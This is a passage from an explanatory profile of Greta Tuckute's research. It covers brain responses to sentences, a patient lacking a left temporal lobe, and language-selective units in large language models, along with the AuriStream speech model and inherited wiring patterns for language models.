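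Eight people, one of them a co-author, listened to 200 six-word sentences three times each. The researchers arranged the responses in a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each of 19,485 reliable voxels. They then used singular value decomposition, a method that summarises a large table with a few underlying patterns. Each pattern, or component, gives every sentence a score. With two components, the response of voxel v to sentence s is approximately:

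response(v, s) ≈ aᵥC₁(s) + bᵥC₂(s)

C₁ and C₂ are the sentence's scores, which are the same for every voxel, while the weights aᵥ and bᵥ differ between voxels. To find out how many components people share, the team derived components from seven volunteers and used them to predict the eighth's responses, leaving out each person in turn. Two components gave the best predictions.

The two components account for 34 per cent of the sentence-related variation in the decomposition, the figure given in Tuckute's thesis. In a stricter test, they predict 29 per cent of the explainable variance in a person left out of the analysis. The preprint summarises the two results as "about 32%".

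The method does not label the components, so the team interpreted them by comparing the scores with 16 sentence properties. Scores on the first component were higher for sentences that were harder to process. They correlated at −0.70 with how common a sentence seemed and at 0.57 with reading time, which the team measured in a separate group by asking people to choose between the correct next word and a wrong one. This independently supports the earlier finding about unusual sentences, since participants listened instead of reading and the team used a different method of analysis. It does not show where the difficulty comes from, because in sentences this short, the difficulty of predicting the next word is hard to separate from the difficulty of fitting it into the sentence.

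The second component seems to reflect how abstract a sentence's meaning is. It correlated most strongly with concreteness (−0.52), which is how closely a sentence is tied to the senses. This interpretation is less certain because abstract sentences also tend to contain slightly more function words, such as prepositions and pronouns.

In the language areas the localizer identified, nearly all voxels responded more strongly to difficult or abstract sentences, while 8 per cent showed the opposite pattern. The share of voxels that responded more strongly to abstract sentences was larger in the temporal areas than in the frontal areas. The components also predicted activity in part of the left visual cortex, where concrete sentences produced the stronger response, even though the volunteers only listened. The volunteers may have been picturing what they heard, or the region may process both language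 and images. The team did not run an imagery localizer, which might have distinguished between these explanations.

Two components are far too few to represent what sentences mean. For example, "My skin feels like melting wax" and "Water drips from the exhaust pipe" receive similar scores on both. Tuckute and colleagues suggest that the remaining two-thirds of the variation reflects differences between people, perhaps in how experience has shaped the meanings they attach to words. That may be partly right, but an experiment with eight people and 200 sentences could easily miss weaker components that people share. The team acknowledges that a larger set of sentences, or a group with more similar language backgrounds, might reveal more components.

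The result also seems to conflict with a 2016 study by Alexander Huth and others, which found areas across much of the cortex tuned to particular kinds of meaning, such as social or numerical content. That study used long stories and started from a model with 985 features based on which words occur together, whereas the new one used isolated sentences and started from the brain responses. Stories also engage areas outside the language network, so both results could be correct.

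### A person born without a left temporal lobe

The frontal and temporal language areas respond so similarly that one set might depend on the other to develop. Researchers need indirect evidence to test this, because they can rarely scan children between the ages of one and three, when language grows fastest. In *Frontal language areas do not emerge in the absence of temporal language areas*, Tuckute, Paunov and colleagues (2022) studied a woman they call EG, who has apparently lacked a left temporal lobe since birth. She learned of this at 25, from a scan taken for another reason. In 2016 she offered to take part in research at MIT, in an email with the subject line "I have an interesting brain". Tuckute worked on the methods, analysis and figures and helped write the first draft, while colleagues collected the data.

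EG scored in the 98th percentile on a test of verbal ability and learned Russian as an adult. Her language network is in her right hemisphere, as expected after early damage to the left, and it looks much like the left-hemisphere network of other people.

EG's left frontal lobe is intact, so researchers could test two accounts of how frontal language areas develop. If these areas develop independently and connect to the temporal ones later, her left frontal lobe should respond to language to some extent, as the less dominant side does in most people. If temporal areas are needed to set up the frontal ones, her left frontal lobe should not respond to language.

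The team gave EG the standard localizer in 2016 and 2019, and compared her with 145 other people. Her left frontal lobe didn't respond more to sentences than to nonwords in either session, but it responded normally to difficult arithmetic, so the tissue works. Tuckute and colleagues conclude that frontal language areas need the temporal ones on the same side in order to develop. They suggest that a nerve pathway already detectable at birth may carry the signals that set up the frontal areas.

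The evidence is consistent with this conclusion but does not establish it. A few people in the comparison group also had no frontal response on their less dominant side, despite having intact temporal lobes. EG's could be absent for reasons unrelated to her missing temporal lobe. One of the team's two statistical methods, which measured how unusual she was among the comparison group, gave p-values of 0.053 for the first session and 0.015 for the second. Repeating the scan makes a measurement error unlikely, but only studying more people like EG could show whether the missing temporal lobe is the cause. The scans also show an adult brain after decades of adaptation, so they cannot show the order in which its areas developed.

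In a follow-up, *The cerebellum specializes for language even in the absence of contralateral neocortical inputs*, Wang, Tuckute and colleagues (2026) found that EG's right cerebellum responds to language, although weakly on average, and that one region of it is selective for language. Each side of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, connects mainly to the opposite side of the cerebral cortex, and many researchers have assumed that it gets its specialised functions from there. EG's left cortex has no working language areas, so the results suggest that the cerebellum may not need input from such areas to specialise for language. The researchers also found responses in the right cerebellum of a 14-year-old girl born without a left hemisphere. Her scan compared listening to stories with rest, so it could not separate language from sound as cleanly as EG's did. The study also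 revised the likely cause of EG's condition from a stroke around the time of birth to a cyst, which may itself have followed a stroke.

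## Current research: studying and building artificial language networks

The Kempner Institute says Tuckute's three research directions inform one another. The third, building networks inspired by biology, responds to companies training language models for reasoning, coding and work with images. MIT SQI explains that this training makes the models harder to use as precise tools for studying one function or region of the brain. To try to get around this problem, Tuckute and her collaborators look for the parts of existing models that process language, and they build smaller models of their own.

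### Language units inside language models

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the localizer that neuroscientists use to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve nonwords, and recorded the activity of every unit at the output of every layer, which comes to 131,072 units in a Llama model with 32 layers of 4,096 units. They then ranked each model's units by how much more strongly they responded to sentences than to nonwords, and treated the top 1 per cent, or a smaller share, as its language units.

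A brain scan can show that an area is active during a task, but not that the task depends on it. In a model, researchers can switch units off and see what fails. The team did this in ten of the models. Mistral-7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without the top 1 per cent of its language units, it produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". With the same number of randomly chosen units removed, it still completed the sentence correctly. On three sets of language tests, removing 0.125 per cent of units caused a large drop in performance (an effect size of 0.8), compared with 0.1 for random units.

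The language units also responded to new material much as the human language network does. They responded most to sentences, less to scrambled words or to sentences with nonsense content words, and least to scrambled nonwords. They also responded less to arithmetic and computer code than to ordinary language. A small set of language units predicted brain responses better than an equally small random set, but this advantage faded as the sets grew.

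These results show that the units are necessary for language, but not that they serve only language. People with damage confined to their language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason, but a language model without its language units can't do any task, because every task reaches it as text. The team also looked for counterparts of two other brain networks by comparing hard with easy arithmetic, and stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. It found specialised reasoning units in only three of ten models and specialised social units in four. It used one test for each ability and no model larger than 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), so such units may be more common than these counts suggest.

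Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, with Tuckute as last author, later used the same method to look for units that handle particular rules of grammar (*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, 2026). They compared seven models' responses to grammatical and ungrammatical versions of sentences, covering 67 grammatical phenomena. When they split the sentences for one phenomenon into halves and ran the localizer on each, the two sets of units overlapped by 63 to 95 per cent, compared with 1 per cent expected by chance. Different kinds of agreement, such as between subject and verb or between determiner and noun ("these books"), used many of the same units. Linguists also group rules for quantifiers and rules for irregular word forms into categories, but the rules within each of these categories mostly didn't share units. In a comparison of 57 languages, those with more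 similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement.

The evidence that the models depend on these units is weaker than the evidence that the units respond consistently. Removing them lowered accuracy on grammatical judgments by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units, but the drop ranged from 20.9 points in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek. In some models, other units may perform the same function or take it over.

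Researchers can also build specialised parts into a model. Tuckute co-authored *Mixture of cognitive reasoners*, a 2026 conference paper on modular models with brain-like specialisation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) cites both this paper and the unit-removal study.

### Brain alignment during training

The localizer also makes it fairer to compare large and small models, because researchers can take the same number of language units from each. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) took 128 units from each of eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to follow brain alignment through training. The models' developers had saved copies, called checkpoints, at intervals during training on about 300 billion tokens. The team compared 34 of these checkpoints with five sets of brain recordings. They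 tested predictions on whole topics or stories left out of the fitting, which avoids the problem of neighbouring sentences that Feghhi and colleagues had identified. On the reading dataset at the centre of that dispute, this stricter test halved the trained models' raw scores.

Alignment barely changed over the first 128 million tokens, then rose steeply and peaked at around 8 billion, less than 3 per cent of the way through training. Scores on tests of formal competence (knowledge of linguistic rules such as subject-verb agreement) followed a similar curve. Functional competence, which includes world knowledge and reasoning, developed later and kept improving after alignment levelled off. Formal scores predicted alignment significantly better than functional scores. The team concludes that the language network mainly represents linguistic form, while other brain systems support broader thinking.

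The timing fits that conclusion but can't establish it. Two measures that both rise early and then level off will correlate even if neither causes the other. The models presumably learn basic word meanings in the same early period, and Kauf and colleagues had found that word meanings contribute more to alignment than word order does. Alignment also rose slightly earlier than the formal scores did. The team suggests this is because the tests mark each answer right or wrong and so miss gradual progress.

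A model can resemble the brain after training on much less text than the 8 billion tokens at which the peak occurred. Hosseini and colleagues found high alignment after 100 million words. The difference may arise because an early checkpoint from a long run has had few updates to its weights, while a model with a small dataset can train on it many times.

The study also qualifies the 2021 finding that better next-word predictors match the brain better. This relationship held up to about 2 billion tokens of training, then faded. Early in training, models that better predicted how much people slow down at words they find hard to process also matched the brain better, but in the larger models this relationship eventually reversed. Model size did not reliably predict alignment when the team compared equal numbers of units.

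Untrained models reached about half the alignment of trained ones, even with whole topics held out. They did best when their architecture combined information across words and marked each word's position. AlKhamissi and colleagues see this as a sign that integrating context matters. Feghhi and colleagues argued that untrained models succeed largely by tracking sentence length and word position, which would also produce this result. All the recordings were of responses to English.

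### From black boxes to readable features

Critics complain that studies like these relate one black box to another. A regression on thousands of numbers from a language model may predict a voxel's activity well without revealing what the numbers or the voxel represent. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) tried to address this problem by translating the model's activity into features that people can understand.

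They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity, b is a constant, and dᵢ is the pattern of activity for feature i. The strength of feature i is fᵢ, which is zero for most features at any given word, so the method is called sparse. To work out what a feature represents, researchers look at the passages of text that activate it most.

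The language model was Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The autoencoder turned the 2,304 numbers from one of Gemma's layers into about 32,000 features, arranged in five nested sets. The first set has to approximate the model's activity alone, so it captures general information, and each later set adds finer detail. Lepori and colleagues added surprisal as a separate predictor to distinguish how hard a sentence is from what it is about.

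The brain data came from the two-component study, in which eight people heard 200 sentences. For each voxel, one regression selected a small number of features, 18 on average, and a ridge regression then set their weights. The selected features predicted responses about as well as the model's full activity did.

Surprisal alone was enough to predict the voxels that respond most to difficult sentences. Predicting voxels that respond to abstract or concrete meanings also required the language features. In 156 of 160 "abstract" voxels, the regression selected a feature for scenes and locations, which lowered the predicted response, and in 144 it selected a feature for emotions and relationships, which raised the predicted response. These results agree with the earlier interpretation of the two components, but they are mainly a check on the method, because both studies used the same brain responses.

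Among the voxels that responded reliably to sentences but fit neither component, the team also found a group of 32 that responded to content about people. It then searched the whole left hemisphere for the same pattern. In five of the eight volunteers, 80 per cent of the matching voxels lay in a region near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes that other researchers associate with reasoning about other minds. Most were outside the language network, consistent with Tuckute's earlier finding that social content has little effect on that network. The volunteers did not do a localizer task for social reasoning, so the team does not claim that these voxels belong to the social network.

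Surprisal explained responses in the frontal areas of the language network relatively well, while responses in the temporal areas depended more on content. The same difference appeared in two other datasets, one with single sentences and one with stories. Features that predicted a voxel in one language area predicted voxels in the other areas almost as well (average scores were 0.51 within an area and 0.50 between areas). They transferred less well between people (0.49, compared with 0.61 within one person).

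One of the two most commonly selected features tracked the number of tokens in a sentence, which has little to do with meaning. Every sentence had six words, but the model splits rare words into several tokens, so the feature indirectly measured how rare the words were. An ordinary encoding model could use the same information without anyone noticing.

The regressions also relied heavily on the 128 most general features, 0.4 per cent of the total. Lepori and colleagues take this as evidence of a deeper correspondence between brains and models than prediction scores alone can show. They acknowledge a simpler explanation, which is that fMRI may blur out finer detail because each voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. They respond that a coarse set of features could still have failed to predict brain activity. With only 200 sentences, however, the study had little chance of finding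 features that matter for just a few kinds of content.

### AuriStream: learning from sound

Tuckute wrote on Bluesky in August 2025 that humans learn language largely through speech, while most language models learn from text already divided into tokens. She is therefore developing models that start from raw audio and work towards language in stages. One of her questions is whether the circuits that identify a speaker in such a model resemble those that handle word meaning.

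In *Representing Speech Through Autoregressive Prediction of Cochlear Tokens*, Tuckute, Kotar and colleagues (2025) introduced a model of this kind called AuriStream. Its first stage, a network called WavCoch, loosely imitates the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that separates sound into frequencies. WavCoch learns to turn a sound wave into a cochleagram, which shows the strength of 211 frequency bands over time. Halfway through the network, the information passes through 13 on-off values. Each of their 2¹³, or 8,192, possible combinations serves as a "cochlear token". WavCoch produces about 200 tokens per second of sound.

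The second stage is a transformer that learns to predict the next cochlear token from those before it, with up to about 20 seconds of context. Like a listener, it uses only sound that has already occurred, whereas some competing models fill in missing pieces using the sound on both sides. The team trained AuriStream on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks, almost seven years of continuous speech, without any text.

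To find out what the model had learned, the researchers trained simple classifiers to identify speech sounds and words from its internal activity. They also measured whether it represented words with similar meanings in similar ways. For example, people had rated the similarity of "water" and "river" 9.8 out of 10, and that of "festival" and "whiskers" 0.2.

| Model | Accuracy, speech sounds | Accuracy, words | Correlation with human similarity ratings |
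|---|---|---|---|
| AuriStream (970 million parameters) | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.125 |
| HuBERT-xl | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.078 |
| WavLM-large | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.105 |
| wav2vec2-large | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.064 |

AuriStream came close to the best models on speech sounds but was well behind on words. The team suspects that HuBERT and WavLM benefit from a training step that groups similar sounds across the whole dataset, which helps them find word-like units. AuriStream had the highest score for word meaning, but the correlation was weak, at 0.125. With a decoder added to transcribe speech, AuriStream got 4.2 per cent of words wrong, compared with 3.4 per cent for WavLM-large.

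AuriStream can also continue a recording, and researchers can turn its predictions back into cochleagrams and sound. It completed the word "she" when given the opening "sh". Given two and a half seconds of speech, it produced several seconds of plausible but increasingly incoherent continuation.

AuriStream resembles human hearing only to a limited extent. Replacing the cochleagram with a standard representation of sound made little difference to how consistently the tokens matched speech sounds (0.347 compared with 0.352). Tuckute and colleagues prefer the cochleagram mainly because they want to move toward biologically plausible models. They acknowledge that AuriStream is not fully realistic and that it learned only from English read aloud. They plan to use more natural speech, closer to what children hear. They tested the model on speech tasks but did not compare it with brain recordings.

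### Model Connectomes: inheriting a wiring pattern

AuriStream, like most artificial networks, starts training with random connections, whereas evolution has already shaped the wiring of a newborn's brain. In *Model Connectomes*, Kotar and Tuckute (2025) tested whether a language model could learn from less text if it inherited a wiring pattern from earlier models. The title refers to the connectome, a map of the connections in a nervous system.

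They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on a dataset of 4 billion tokens, then removed the 20 per cent of weights closest to zero. They reset each remaining weight to +0.02 or −0.02, keeping only its sign, and trained the model again. After six generations, about 25 per cent of the original connections remained. The resulting pattern specifies which connections exist and whether each starts out positive or negative, but not the exact values that the earlier models learned.

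Kotar and Tuckute then started a new model from this pattern and trained it on a separate set of 100 million tokens, about a childhood's worth of language. They compared it with two models trained on the same text, one with a random pattern of equally few connections and one with all its connections and ordinary random weights.

The model with the inherited pattern predicted text better than the other two. It also scored higher on HellaSwag, which tests choosing plausible continuations, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge and reasoning. The model with the random pattern predicted text worst, so the benefit came from which connections survived, not just from having fewer. In an exploratory test, a larger model with 109 million surviving connections trained on the small dataset roughly matched a standard 124-million-weight model trained on the large one.

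The comparisons with people were less clear. The inherited pattern gave the best peak match to the reading times of 179 people, but such matches tend to get worse as models learn more, which makes them hard to interpret. On brain responses to the 1,000 sentences from the drive-and-suppress study, the model reached a correlation of 0.32 out of a possible 0.56, which was higher than the random-pattern model's score but similar to the ordinary model's. When the researchers used only the top 1 per cent of language units (92 units), the scores fell and varied between training runs.

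The method makes learning more efficient only for the last model, because the earlier models had already trained repeatedly on the larger dataset. Kotar and Tuckute present this first phase as a counterpart to evolution, but they don't claim to reproduce how evolution works. Brains do not evolve by starting with every possible connection and losing some in each generation, although they do lose excess connections as they develop.

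### Remarks on AI systems

In the MIT SQI profile, Tuckute asks whether AI systems could become efficient enough to need one example instead of the fifty they need now. Model Connectomes is a step towards learning from less data, though it still uses 100 million tokens.

She also asks about systems that could infer a speaker's emotional tone or recognise irony. In an early test of the first ability, AuriStream with an added classifier identified the emotion in recorded speech 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.6 per cent for WavLM-large. The team did not test it on irony.

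Tuckute says that people who want to build intelligent systems and understand their own minds need "quantitatively accurate models", just as anyone replacing a heart valve should have a good model of the heart.
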